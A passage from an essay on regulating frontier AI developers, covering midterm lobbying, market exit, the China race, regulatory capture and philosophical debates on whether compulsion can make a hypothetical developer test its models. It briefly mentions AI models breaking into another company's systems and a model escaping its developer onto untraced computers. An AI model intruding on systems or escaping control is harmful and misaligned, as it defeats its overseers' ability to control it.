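*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the non-profit doesn't spend the money on elections.

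The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who designed the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but the RAISE Act survived. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the role of their president, Brockman, and he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

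The 41 winners Leading the Future backed are weak evidence of its influence, because many were in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending on races went to contested general-election races. Some of the winners don't share the group's views. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians who want to be re-elected have to take that into account.

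Money is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal AI law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that it would need 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with only 41 of the 100 senators. Public First has to win over a much larger group to get the rules it wants, even with Democrats in control of both houses from January.

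### Leaving the market

A company can also refuse, or threaten to refuse, to sell its product where it dislikes the law, hoping that disappointed customers will complain to their politicians. Technology companies made this threat in Colorado, where, according to Taft, many people in the industry said the 2024 law would make companies avoid doing business. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed, and signed the EU's Code of Practice two years later.

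Leaving a market to avoid its rules is expensive. If Larkfield left the EU, it would give up the 37 million dollars a day it earns there, and Denholm would readily take its customers. Developers can't escape the rules by moving their head offices, since the EU's AI Act and the American state laws apply to companies based elsewhere. A small state is easier to leave than the EU, which may be one reason Colorado's legislators took the warnings seriously.

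The threat to move would be more serious if a country limited model training directly, which no current law does. Larkfield could then train its models abroad and still sell them at home, unless the law also banned the sale of models that broke the limit. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies choose where to train partly based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". But data centres take years to build, and Anthropic already has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing. A quick move would be impractical for such a company, even if its next data centre could go anywhere.

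### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

American politicians and AI companies often argue that if regulation slows American developers, Chinese ones will overtake them. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", and points out that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation delays developers enough to matter, and the leading country gains more security from its lead than it loses by rushing.

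Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%. Training had become cheaper, developers published much of their work, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Despite American limits on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models.

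More recent evidence also suggests a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind proprietary ones. This is a rough guide to the gap with China, because many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, but it leaves out models that American companies haven't released. But a four-month lead can also make people more afraid of regulation, because a six-month delay could lose it. Abiri argues that a few months' advantage is a poor reason to accept lasting risks. That is convincing unless AI is about to speed up its own development, in which case a few months might decide who controls the technology.

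A slower American industry might also slow the Chinese one. Abiri quotes another paper's claim that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If so, Chinese developers would have less to copy when American ones paused, though nobody knows how much that would slow them.

China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, although supporters of the argument often assume that Chinese developers face none. The rules include security assessments and registration for services offered to the public. Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But the process became faster. Regulators approved 11 companies within weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The government had also dropped a plan to license every service in advance, apparently to help the industry.

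China's rules mainly govern what AI services tell the public, including whether their output respects "core socialist values". The rules don't limit how fast a company may train a more capable model. Abiri has shown that Chinese companies work under regulation, but that doesn't mean China would accept a limit on development if the United States adopted one.

Abiri also argues that good regulation can save time. After American drug companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviews in 1992, the typical review time fell from 26.6 months to about 10. Start-ups that completed a British programme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though the programme may have picked the more promising ones. These examples are good replies to the claim that every rule is a heavy burden, but they don't help anyone who wants regulation to slow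 the race, because a rule that did so would cause the delay that Cruz is worried about.

The claim about security is the hardest to test. Its supporters say that the leading country can deter attacks and that early advantages in intelligence and cyber operations will grow. Abiri replies that rushed AI creates dangers at home and that rivals soon get the same abilities. The accidents of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without China's involvement. But an American developer that skips safety tests is a danger whether or not China is ahead, and a Chinese lead might be dangerous as well. Neither side has a way to compare the two risks.

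The argument is therefore weak against laws like SB 53, because publishing a framework or reporting an accident takes very little time. It is much stronger against a strict limit on training that binds only American companies, which would leave the United States in Larkfield's position when Denholm races. A shared limit would avoid that, but Abiri finds that Washington rejects strict international caps on frontier models and that Beijing warns against any framework that might contain its progress. President Trump still wants to keep the United States ahead, according to Boston 25 News.

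### Do large developers use regulation against small ones?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulation so much that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects some of this in AI because companies can exploit competition between governments that each want to lead. The usual worry is that the biggest developers will support expensive rules that their smaller rivals can't afford.

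Compliance often costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million pays 2% of its revenue, while Larkfield, with revenue of $68 billion, pays 0.015%. Abiri, who favours regulation, admits that American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis placed a heavier burden on small banks. Nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or other loans. Small tracking suppliers also lost ground when websites dropped suppliers under the GDPR.

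The frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from their main duties. A start-up that grows past the revenue threshold would have to hire some lawyers and safety staff, but it could afford them by then. Colorado is a better example of the danger, because the replacement for its 2024 law has no exemption for small businesses that use AI (Alston & Bird, 2026). The law became weaker after xAI sued, but it also came to cover more small businesses, though there is no sign that xAI asked for that.

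The big developers have not acted together either. People linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides of the same elections, and xAI has sued states over rules that its rivals accept. Anthropic would gain from strict safety rules if it already does most of what they require and its competitors don't. But such rules are meant to make careless companies spend more on safety. They would be a case of regulatory capture if they also made small companies pay for paperwork that didn't make anyone safer.

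A better argument for capture is that developers have kept the rules weak for everyone. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing, and New York replaced its ban on dangerous releases with a text close to California's. Legislators might have chosen mild laws without any pressure, because they were regulating a new technology and feared driving it away. But they depended on the companies for much of what they knew about the technology.

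The risk of regulatory capture would grow if governments began to license frontier models. A licensing office could delay a newcomer for months, and it would probably hire many of its experts from the largest developers. Requiring licences only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power would exempt small companies at first. As computing became cheaper, more of them would cross the threshold, and the office would have to decide whether to raise it. The large developers would supply much of the evidence for that decision.

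## Can compulsion change what an agent wants, or only what it does?

Developers look for ways around a rule because they still want what it restricts. If a law could change what they wanted, legislators would not have to foresee every way around it. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether compulsion, meaning force or the threat of a sanction, can do this. Many had religion in mind, because governments used to fine and imprison people for belonging to the wrong church.

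To apply their arguments to AI, suppose a government orders Larkfield to test every new model for the ability to attack a power grid before releasing it. Larkfield's managers think the tests are a waste of time. The order may make them run the tests, but it is harder to see how it could make them care about the results.

### Locke: force cannot produce belief

John Locke argued in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that governments should not use force to bring people to the true religion, partly because force would not work. Locke did not state the second step below, but his argument needs it.

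1. A government's special power is force. It can take away people's property, freedom or lives.
2. Force works on the will, by giving people a reason to choose one action over another.
3. Nobody can choose what to believe. Only "light and evidence" change opinions, and prison supplies neither.
4. Force therefore cannot produce belief.
5. A religion saves people only if they sincerely believe it. Worship without belief just adds hypocrisy to their sins.
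6. A government that uses force to save souls therefore fails at its own aim.

The claim that nobody can choose what to believe is easy to check. Someone offered £1,000 to believe that Madrid is in France can say that it is, but can't make themselves believe it.

Locke's argument gives no reason to think that the order to Larkfield will fail, because managers can decide to run a test and a threat can influence that decision. Locke also accepted this use of force. He thought governments exist to protect people's lives, liberty, health and possessions, and may punish anyone who violates them. But his argument does imply that an order to be worried would fail. If managers think their model is harmless, a penalty can't make them believe it is dangerous. It could only make them say so, perhaps in the company's safety framework.

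Larkfield's founder can't decide to stop wanting to beat Denholm, just as people can't decide what to believe. But a company's aims also depend on its charter and pay schemes, which people choose. A legislature could forbid bonuses for early release, and Larkfield's board could comply within a week. Locke's obstacle is therefore smaller for a company than for a person, although the people in charge would keep their own wishes and might find other ways to reward speed.

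### Proast: force can make people look

The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), agreed that only reasons can convince the mind, but argued that force can still help "indirectly and at a distance". Most people, he observed, take their religion from their upbringing, from people they admire or from worldly advantage. Then they read only their own side's defenders, grow more confident, and get angry with anyone who suggests looking again. Arguments can't persuade people who won't listen, but a moderate penalty might make them ask whether their religion is worth the trouble, and arguments could then persuade them.

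Larkfield's managers resemble Proast's churchgoers. They want to sell the model, they read reassuring reports from the people who built it, and they find the safety team tiresome. If the threat behind the order makes them run the test and the model shuts down a simulated grid on the second day, that evidence will probably change their minds. Anthropic's 2026 review of its old test runs produced a similar surprise without any legal order, and a government could compel reviews of that kind.

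Proast thought that severe punishment defeats its purpose because its victims conclude that a religion with such methods must be false, and bystanders start to admire the victims. He wanted penalties just heavy enough to outweigh the prejudice that kept people from thinking. A penalty that offset the value to Larkfield of being a month ahead would run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company might not consider that moderate.

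Proast's scheme has a worse difficulty. His penalties fall on people who refuse the church's teaching, whether or not they have thought about it. A dissenter who had studied the question for ten years would go on paying, while a conformist who had never considered it would pay nothing. Officials can see who is in church but not who is thinking. Similarly, a regulator can see whether Larkfield has filed a summary of its tests but not whether any manager read the results. An order to run the test works better than an order to publish something, because a real test produces evidence that is hard to ignore, though a sham test produces none.

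### Waldron's verdict

Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, concluded that Locke's case could no longer dissuade a would-be persecutor. He read it as an argument that persecutors had chosen a means that could not achieve their end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy* sets out two of Waldron's objections. The first is that Locke's argument counters only one motive for persecution, so it does not apply to a ruler who persecutes to keep the peace and is content with outward conformity. The second is that Proast was right that force can change beliefs indirectly. Waldron concluded that Locke "radically underestimates the complexity of the problem".

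Other scholars think Waldron attacked the wrong target. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, objects that Waldron was wrong to suppose Locke approached the question from the persecutors' side. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* suggests that the uselessness of force was only a supporting point in Locke's theory. But Tate also holds that Locke gave up the argument that force is useless when he answered Proast, and relied on others. Proast seems to have won on the narrow question of whether force can ever help to change a mind.

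An AI regulator is like Waldron's peace-keeping ruler. The regulator wants the lights to stay on, and doesn't need Larkfield's managers to be sincere. So even if Locke had been right about belief, a government could still order the test with some hope of success.

### Inquiry under orders

Compelled testing differs from most compelled conduct because its success can depend on whether the tester wants to find faults. A driver who resents the speed limit can obey it as well as one who approves of it, but a tester who would rather not find a fault can follow every instruction and still miss it.

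The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two defences of Locke. Paul Bou-Habib argues that Locke cared about sincere inquiry, and that inquiry made only under duress is insincere. Richard Vernon argues that we want to hold the right beliefs for the right reasons, so we would not agree to a system in which irrelevant pressures could shape them. A problem close to the one Vernon describes could arise at Larkfield if the law sets a pass mark and the model scores just under the danger level. The managers may then stop asking whether the model is safe, because they can ask the easier question of whether it passed.

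Bou-Habib's objection is weaker against a company than against a person, because in a company the people under duress and the people who inquire can be different. Larkfield's managers comply because the company faces a penalty, but engineers do the testing, and many of them took the job because they wanted to know the answer. The order gives them time, computing power and a reason for testing that the managers can't dismiss. This argument fails if the managers choose testers for their tact or tie their pay to the release date. A legislature can reduce that risk by requiring an outside tester, though a tester paid by Larkfield also has a reason not to look too closely.

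### Can compelled conduct become willing?

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal accepted that nobody can believe at will, but thought that people who go to Mass and mix with the faithful tend to come to share their faith (Jolley, 2017, *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*). Proast's penalties for staying away from church could work in the same way.

The idea that practice forms character is much older. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle doubted that argument could improve most people, because it works only on those whose habits have already taught them to love what is noble. He thought the rest obey fear. But he also thought a restrained life stops being painful once people are used to it, so laws should govern how the young grow up. Adults need practice too, so he wanted laws to cover the whole of life. He added that people hate anyone who opposes their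 impulses, even rightly, but don't find the law burdensome when it does the same.

Some of this applies to Larkfield. After five releases, testing for grid attacks would be an ordinary part of a launch, and engineers who joined later would never have known anything else. A safety manager who holds up a release could point to the law, which colleagues would find easier to accept than one person's judgment. The order would also create jobs for testers, who would argue in meetings for more testing. Unlike a person, a company can change what it wants by changing who works there.

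Whether the habit takes hold depends on whether restraint becomes less painful over time. It does for Aristotle's citizens, because the pain comes from their own appetites, which adapt. Larkfield's pain comes from competition. If the order binds only Larkfield, the tenth delay loses as many customers to Denholm as the first did, and every launch gives Larkfield's managers a new reason to resent the tests. If Denholm must run the tests too, the managers have little left to resent, and testing is more likely to become something nobody questions.

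Thomas Aquinas took up Aristotle's view in the thirteenth century. In *Human Law*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, he wrote that good advice is enough for people with a good disposition, but that others respond only to force and fear. He thought these others should be restrained so that they at least leave everyone else in peace and, through habit, may come to do willingly what they first did out of fear. That would be a step towards what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting a rule as a standard for one's own conduct.

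If the order makes Larkfield test properly and fix what it finds, people who rely on the grid are safer from the first release, whatever the managers think. A change in the managers' attitude would matter only for dangers the order doesn't cover, or after its repeal.

In the industries we looked at, we found no clear case of a company that resisted a rule and later came to want what the rule required. Compulsion can also create bad habits. At the day-care centres in Haifa, parents who had become used to paying a fine for lateness kept coming late after the fine was removed.

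### Asking too much

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, also warned legislators against demanding virtue all at once. He argued that because most people are imperfect, human law should forbid only the more serious vices, those that most people can avoid, and above all those that harm others, such as murder and theft. If the law demands more than imperfect people can bear, they come to despise the rules and "erupt into worse evils".

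Suppose the government ordered Larkfield to prove that its model could never help anyone attack a power grid. No developer can prove that, so Larkfield would have to stop selling models or pretend to comply. If Denholm was pretending, the honest people at Larkfield would lose the argument against doing the same. Once the company had faked one test, it would find it easier to fake others that it could have carried out honestly. On Aquinas's reasoning, the government should begin with tests that developers already know how to run and add harder ones as the methods improve.

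The American car standards of 1970 are the obvious counterexample to Aquinas's gradual approach, because Congress set limits that the industry said were impossible to meet, and the result was the catalytic converter. But the carmakers won several years' delay, so the change was a little more gradual than the statute required. Officials could also measure the exhaust. Where nobody can measure the result, companies are more likely to respond to an impossible demand with paperwork that only looks like compliance.

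### What a government may compel, and what it can achieve

Proast believed that if force is useful for saving souls, somebody must have the right to use it, because God would not have left mankind without the means. This confuses whether a government may rightly compel something with whether compulsion would work. Locke argued about the two questions separately. He wrote that even if force could change minds, neither God nor the consent of the people had given rulers authority over anyone's faith. He also argued that since rulers disagree about religion, most would use that authority to spread error.

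Modern writers separate the questions too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided the law would be effective and no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought immorality could be reason enough for a law even where nobody suffered harm, but he still weighed "factors of principle" and "factors of expediency". On either view the government may order Larkfield to test its models, since the people who would lose their electricity never agreed to take the risk. The two views give different answers about other orders it might give.

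| Order to Larkfield | May a government rightly give it? | Would it achieve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named test before every release | Yes, to protect other people's lives and property | Mostly, if an inspector can repeat the test |
| Search for dangers that no named test covers | Yes, for the same reason | Poorly, because outsiders can't see how hard the company looked |
| Make every manager sign a statement that slower development is right | No, if Locke's reasoning about faith extends to other opinions | No, because it would collect signatures and change no minds |
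| Let officials read staff's private messages for signs of carelessness | Doubtful, because of the loss of privacy | Perhaps, until staff stopped writing such things down |

A law's rightness and its effectiveness affect each other. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey laws largely because they think them legitimate, and that we exaggerate the effect of threats. The legal scholar Paul Robinson warns that when a law strays too far from what people already accept, they attach no stigma to breaking it. An order that Larkfield's staff thought absurd would therefore be less effective inside the company, even if the government had the right to give it.

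Locke's point about mistaken rulers also applies to AI regulation. Alex Tuckness reads Locke's later work as holding that a principle is sound only if it still serves its purpose when fallible people apply it everywhere. An order to run a test meets this standard fairly well. If an official picks a pointless test, developers lose some time and learn little. An order to build models in one particular way is riskier, because a mistaken official would put the same flaw into every company's product.

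### The duties that law enforces badly

In 1916 the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave an address, *The Limits of Effective Legal Action*, published the following year. Pound thought that law suited some jobs and not others, and that using it to answer every social alarm could ruin it even for the jobs it did well. The order to Larkfield runs into all five of the difficulties he described.

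Courts have trouble establishing facts. A judge who had to decide whether Larkfield had tested its model thoroughly would depend on Larkfield's own records. Some duties, such as taking a test result seriously, are also too intangible to enforce, however much they matter. Pound recalled that judges in Rome and in England had tried and failed to turn gratitude into a legal duty.

People can also do serious harm in ways too subtle for a court to catch. Pound's examples were gossip and intrigue within families, which can do lasting damage without anyone committing a provable wrong. Larkfield could give its testers two weeks when they need eight, hand them the model before its last round of training, or announce the release date before scheduling the test. None of this would clearly breach the order unless its drafters had thought of it.

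Courts also have limited remedies. They mostly order people to pay money or to do or stop doing something specific, and many wrongs can't be fixed by either. A judge can make Larkfield repeat a test but can't make its engineers curious, and no judgment would undo a blackout.

Finally, enforcing a law requires somebody with a motive to complain, testify or prosecute. Larkfield's employees know that it skipped the test, but the people endangered by the untested model don't. Lawmakers could protect whistleblowers or require a licence before release.

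The difficulties Pound identified are reasons to make the order narrow, with a named test that an outsider can repeat before the model goes on sale. But a narrow order misses any danger the test does not cover. Legislators might want to add a general duty to look for other dangers, since whistleblowers could cite it, though Pound thought courts enforce that kind of duty badly.

### Teubner's three failures

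The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner saw a more fundamental problem than proof and remedies. When he wrote *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984), he was working with the theory that modern society consists of separate systems, each of which sustains itself through its own operations. Courts build new decisions on old ones, and businesses turn payments into more payments. On this theory, a legislature can change the conditions to which a business reacts in its own terms, but it can't make the business adopt the legislature's purposes.

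Krimpedia's *Trilema regulatório* quotes three ways regulation can fail on this theory. In the first, the law "creates no change in behavour" in the regulated field. In the second, which Teubner called over-legalization, the law intrudes so heavily that it damages the field's ability to sustain itself. In the third, which he called the over-socialization of law, the field stays intact but the law is damaged, because it takes over the aims or habits of the people it was meant to govern.

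Larkfield might give the required test to a junior employee, file the result and build models as before. Or officials might prescribe the test in such detail that researchers spent their days on forms and stopped inventing better tests, so that knowledge about dangerous models grew more slowly than it would have without the order. Or officials who did not know what a good test was might ask the developers, and "adequate testing" would come to mean whatever Larkfield and Denholm already did. California's SB 53 is exposed to this last danger, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on sentences that OpenAI had written.

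Teubner's remedy was "reflexive law", set out in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*. Legislators would shape the procedures by which an organisation governs itself instead of dictating results. SB 53 and the White House Accord look much like this. Such measures may avoid over-legalization, but a company that wants to race can follow every procedure and still race.

The theory is also better at classifying failures than at predicting them. It has no measure of how much intrusion is too much, so a critic can fit almost any disappointing law under one of its headings afterwards. Some laws have also avoided all three kinds of failure. The car standards, for example, changed what manufacturers built without ruining the industry or letting it write the limits. Teubner could answer that they worked in the industry's own terms, since a car without a certificate earned no money.

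### Veitch on AI developers

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, writes directly about AI companies and is more pessimistic than Pound or Teubner. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that developers have done much of what people object to lawfully, or inside loopholes, by using legal rights to secure quick and very large returns. Veitch calls this "venture legalism". He thinks law is an unreliable check on power because it so often authorises it. Until the 1990s, for example, English law let a husband rape his wife with no legal consequence, even though England was regarded as a country under the rule of law. Veitch also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that governments are customers of the companies they regulate. A government that ran its tax office on Larkfield's model might be reluctant to take it off the market.

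These are reasons to expect weak laws, and the rules now in force are indeed mild. The same reasons don't show that a strong law would fail. Veitch thinks that holding the power of AI to account might require giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property and individual legal personality, because they sustain the capitalist economy. But Congress made drug companies prove that their products worked, and made carmakers cut exhaust pollution, without giving up either.

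Veitch's second claim is that AI is moving out of law's reach altogether. He borrows the term "a-legality" from the philosopher Hans Lindahl for conduct that is neither legal nor illegal because those categories don't apply to it. Veitch writes that applying the law to an AI agent that acts by itself would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse, because the agent is not a legal person, has no intentions in the legal sense and does not respond to sanctions.

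Veitch's comparison with horses weakens his argument, because courts have long held owners responsible for their horses. The order to test is also addressed to Larkfield, a company with managers and assets to lose. Veitch accepts that a company's own conduct, such as copying other people's work to train a model, is either legal or illegal. The harder case is a model that has escaped its developer and runs on untraced computers, because an order to Larkfield might then achieve nothing. That is a reason to compel the test before release, and perhaps during training, while the developer still controls the model.

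## Can a company obey a law because it is the law?

If Larkfield tests its models only because it fears a penalty, it will stop once the penalty goes or it learns how to avoid detection. If it accepts that the law settles the matter, it will go on testing even when nobody is checking. Legal philosophers disagree about how often people obey laws for that reason. They have mostly argued about individuals, and a company is a harder case.

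### Law as a threat

In 1832 the English jurist John Austin defined a law as the command of a sovereign who threatens to punish disobedience. The sovereign is the person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody else. As Schauer (2010) points out in *The Best Laid Plans*, Austin also defined duty by the threat of punishment. A person has a duty to obey a command if he is "liable to evil" for ignoring it. If California could never punish Larkfield for skipping a test, Austin would conclude that Larkfield had no legal duty to run it.

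In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes reached a similar view by thinking about what clients want from their lawyers. He advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" does. The bad man wants to know what the courts will do to him and doesn't care what is right, so he sees a legal duty as only a prediction that he will suffer if he does or fails to do certain things.

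Holmes then asked how a fine for doing something differs from a tax of the same size. He could think of only two legal differences, both minor. Courts won't enforce a contract to do something illegal, and someone who pays all the damages for a joint wrong can't make the others pay their share. He similarly thought that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it.

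Holmes used the bad man to stop students confusing law with morals, not to recommend his way of life. He thought practising law tends to make people good citizens. But a developer that treats SB 53's penalty as a price is reading the law as the bad man would.

### Hart's gunman

H. L. A. Hart thought, unlike Austin and Holmes, that a legal obligation is more than the likelihood of being punished. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a gunman who orders somebody to hand over his money. We would say that the victim was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to pay. "He was obliged" means that he paid because he expected to be shot otherwise, whereas having an obligation doesn't depend on a person's motives or chances of escape. If an obligation were just a prediction of punishment, it would be contradictory to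 say that a man still has an obligation to report for military service when he has bribed the police and nobody will ever come for him.

Hart also describes an observer who watches a traffic signal until he can predict that cars will probably stop when it turns red. To him, the red light is a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who take what Hart calls the internal point of view treat the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who drives through. Someone who rejects the rules and watches only for punishment takes an external point of view. Hart thought that any society contains both kinds of people, and that Austin's and Holmes's definitions of law left out the first. He asked why law should not be just as concerned with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody tells him what that is.

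According to Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), people who accept a rule in Hart's sense intend to follow it, criticise others who break it, don't object when others make the same criticism, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong" when they do so. They don't have to approve of the rule morally, and they can have any motive for accepting it, including long-term self-interest. For example, a judge might apply the law only to collect a salary.

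That matters for companies, because a desire for profit doesn't rule out the internal point of view. It is less clear whether someone who always calculates their advantage could take it. *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* discusses an argument that its author once accepted but came to doubt, that if people really accept rules, the theory that they always choose by calculating their advantage must be false. Such a person might see the benefit of being committed to a rule, but each new chance to gain by breaking it would test the commitment.

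### Reasons that keep other reasons out

Hart's student Joseph Raz explained what such a commitment involves in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). People weigh most reasons against one another, but Raz thought some reasons were "exclusionary", meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. One of his examples is Ann, who hears late one evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse that night. The offer may be excellent, but she is too tired to trust her judgment, so she refuses it without weighing its merits. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, even though it doesn't make the investment any worse.

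Suppose that skipping a test would give Larkfield a month's lead, which is worth far more than California's expected penalty. The law will hardly affect the decision if the managers weigh it as one consideration among many, but if they treat it as an exclusionary reason, they ignore the gain. They might still consider reasons that the rule was never meant to exclude, such as the need to release a model quickly to stop a cyberattack that has already begun.

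Raz thought people should treat an order this way only when it comes from a legitimate authority. An authority is legitimate, in his view, when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by judging each case themselves. Racing managers resemble Ann because they have to judge a model's danger while a rival is about to launch. But Larkfield's engineers know far more about the model than any official in Sacramento. If officials chose a useless test, Raz's argument would give Larkfield no reason to defer to them.

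### How many people obey the law as such?

Schauer, an American legal scholar, accepts Hart's claim that law is possible without sanctions, though in *Was Austin Right after All?* he doubts that the difference between being obliged and having an obligation damages Austin as much as lawyers think. His main challenge, in *The Force of Law* (2015), is about how many people obey the law because it is the law. *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016), Greenberg's review of the book, sets out the argument. Most people don't practise cannibalism, but the law has nothing to do with it, and people also refrain from theft because they think it wrong. Schauer therefore asks who would follow the law without fear of punishment, after deciding on every other ground that they should do something else. Philosophers often illustrate this with a stop sign in an empty desert.

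Schauer thinks that few people pass this test. When officials don't enforce a rule and people don't want to do what it requires, more than half often ignore it. His examples include jury service, pet licences, carpool lanes, and tax on income that nobody else reports to the authorities. In *Do People Obey the Law?* (2014), Schauer agrees with another scholar that people are less inclined to obey authority than most of us suppose. He concludes that when law changes behaviour, it does so mostly through threats.

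There is little direct evidence on whether a company can obey a law because it is the law. Yasmin Dawood's *Coercion and the Law* (The New Rambler, 2015) describes an experiment in which people judged a teacher who broke a rule requiring anonymous marking. In the abstract they favoured following rules, but when following this one would have caused an injustice, they preferred the better outcome. Dawood points out that it was a school rule, not a law, and that in a related study lawyers disapproved of the breach more when the rule was mandatory. She also notes that about half of the income that nobody else reports goes untaxed, even though tax evasion is a serious crime. So the threat of punishment alone doesn't reliably make people comply either.

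The best-known evidence on the other side is Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws such as those on parking, littering, noise and shoplifting. Their moral views mattered most to whether they reported obeying. People who thought the police and courts legitimate also reported obeying more, while fear of punishment mattered much less. Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Schauer objects that they probably approved of these laws anyway, so Tyler's results don't show that they would obey a law they thought wrong.

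In *The Good, The Bad, and The Puzzled*, Miotto separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that most people comply with most laws because of threats. Miotto thinks the evidence contradicts this. People often don't know what the criminal law says and assume it matches their own sense of justice, so they can hardly be responding to its details. The second claim is that when a law does change what people do, it usually works through threats. That could be true even if most compliance has nothing to do with fear.

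The second claim is the important one for AI, because developers don't need a law to make them do what they would have done anyway. Racing developers also resemble the people in Schauer's list more than those in Tyler's survey. Most people in Chicago had little to gain by littering, while a developer may have a lot to gain by releasing a model early.

### Laws that create moral reasons

Greenberg thinks Schauer has overlooked a third way law works, besides threats and obedience for its own sake. A law can change the circumstances, and so change what morality requires. Schauer assumes instead that moral reasons exist independently of the law, so that anyone who acts on them would have acted the same way without it.

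Greenberg imagines a community with a problem that several schemes could solve, each only if many people take part. People disagree about which is best, and until they settle on one, nobody has a duty to contribute to any particular scheme. Then the legislature picks a scheme, sets up a way to take part, and threatens penalties for staying out. Most people will now probably join, so contributing to this scheme will do some good, while contributing to any other probably won't, and it may be unfair to leave the work to everyone else. People who care about fairness therefore have a new reason to take part, even if they would have preferred a different scheme and don't expect a penalty.

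Larkfield and Denholm could be in this position. Before any law, both might agree that somebody ought to test for attacks on power grids, but neither would have a duty to run a particular test at a particular stage. If a law names the test and Denholm runs it, Larkfield would then gain from Denholm's restraint by skipping it. Denholm's caution made caution more profitable for Larkfield in the assurance game, whereas in Greenberg's argument it makes racing unfair, which gives Larkfield a reason to hold back even if racing would be profitable.

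On this account, a penalty can influence a company that never expects to pay it, because the penalty makes its rivals more likely to comply. The account also gives some support to Tyler. People may think it wrong to park across a neighbour's drive, but without any law they would not all park in the same places for the same lengths of time. So the law shapes the behaviour even of people who follow parking rules because they approve of them.

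Hughes (2013) goes further in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, arguing that a law can bind people without any threat. He says safety guidelines matter because of facts about safety that were true before anybody wrote them, while laws can create new duties. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an AI accident and New York gives them 72 hours. Nothing about AI accidents makes 15 days the right deadline, but a developer that reports on the sixteenth day in California is late because the legislature chose that number. Hughes imagines a society of very good people who publish rules about property and have no police. Once most of them follow the rules, the rest have a strong moral reason to do so too, even if other rules would suit them better.

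The founders of AI companies are not a society of very good people, and there are two reasons to doubt that fairness will do much without force. First, the duty of fairness depends on what rivals actually do. Larkfield's duty is weaker if Denholm is cheating, or if a foreign developer competing for the same customers never runs the test. Second, frontier developers care a great deal about what the law requires of them, and Schauer thinks a law can settle a question without threats only when people don't much mind the answer, as with which side of the road to drive on.

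Schauer also observes that in a legal system that normally uses penalties, a law without them may suggest that lawmakers aren't serious. A developer might draw the same conclusion from SB 53's low maximum fine. Greenberg's argument works best when penalties are heavy enough to make nearly everyone comply, because fairness then gives companies another reason to keep complying.

### Should a company break the law when it pays?

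In a 1982 article on takeover bids, *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, the American company law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations merely because they exist. They treated the penalty as a measure of how much the legislature wants companies to give up to comply, and said that managers should break a rule when doing so is worth more to the company than the penalty. Their argument did not cover laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

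For some rules, it is common sense that a company may break the rule and accept the penalty. Most people don't think a delivery company is wicked if its vans sometimes park illegally and it pays the tickets. The delivery may be worth more than the inconvenience, and a ban with no exceptions would delay everyone's parcels.

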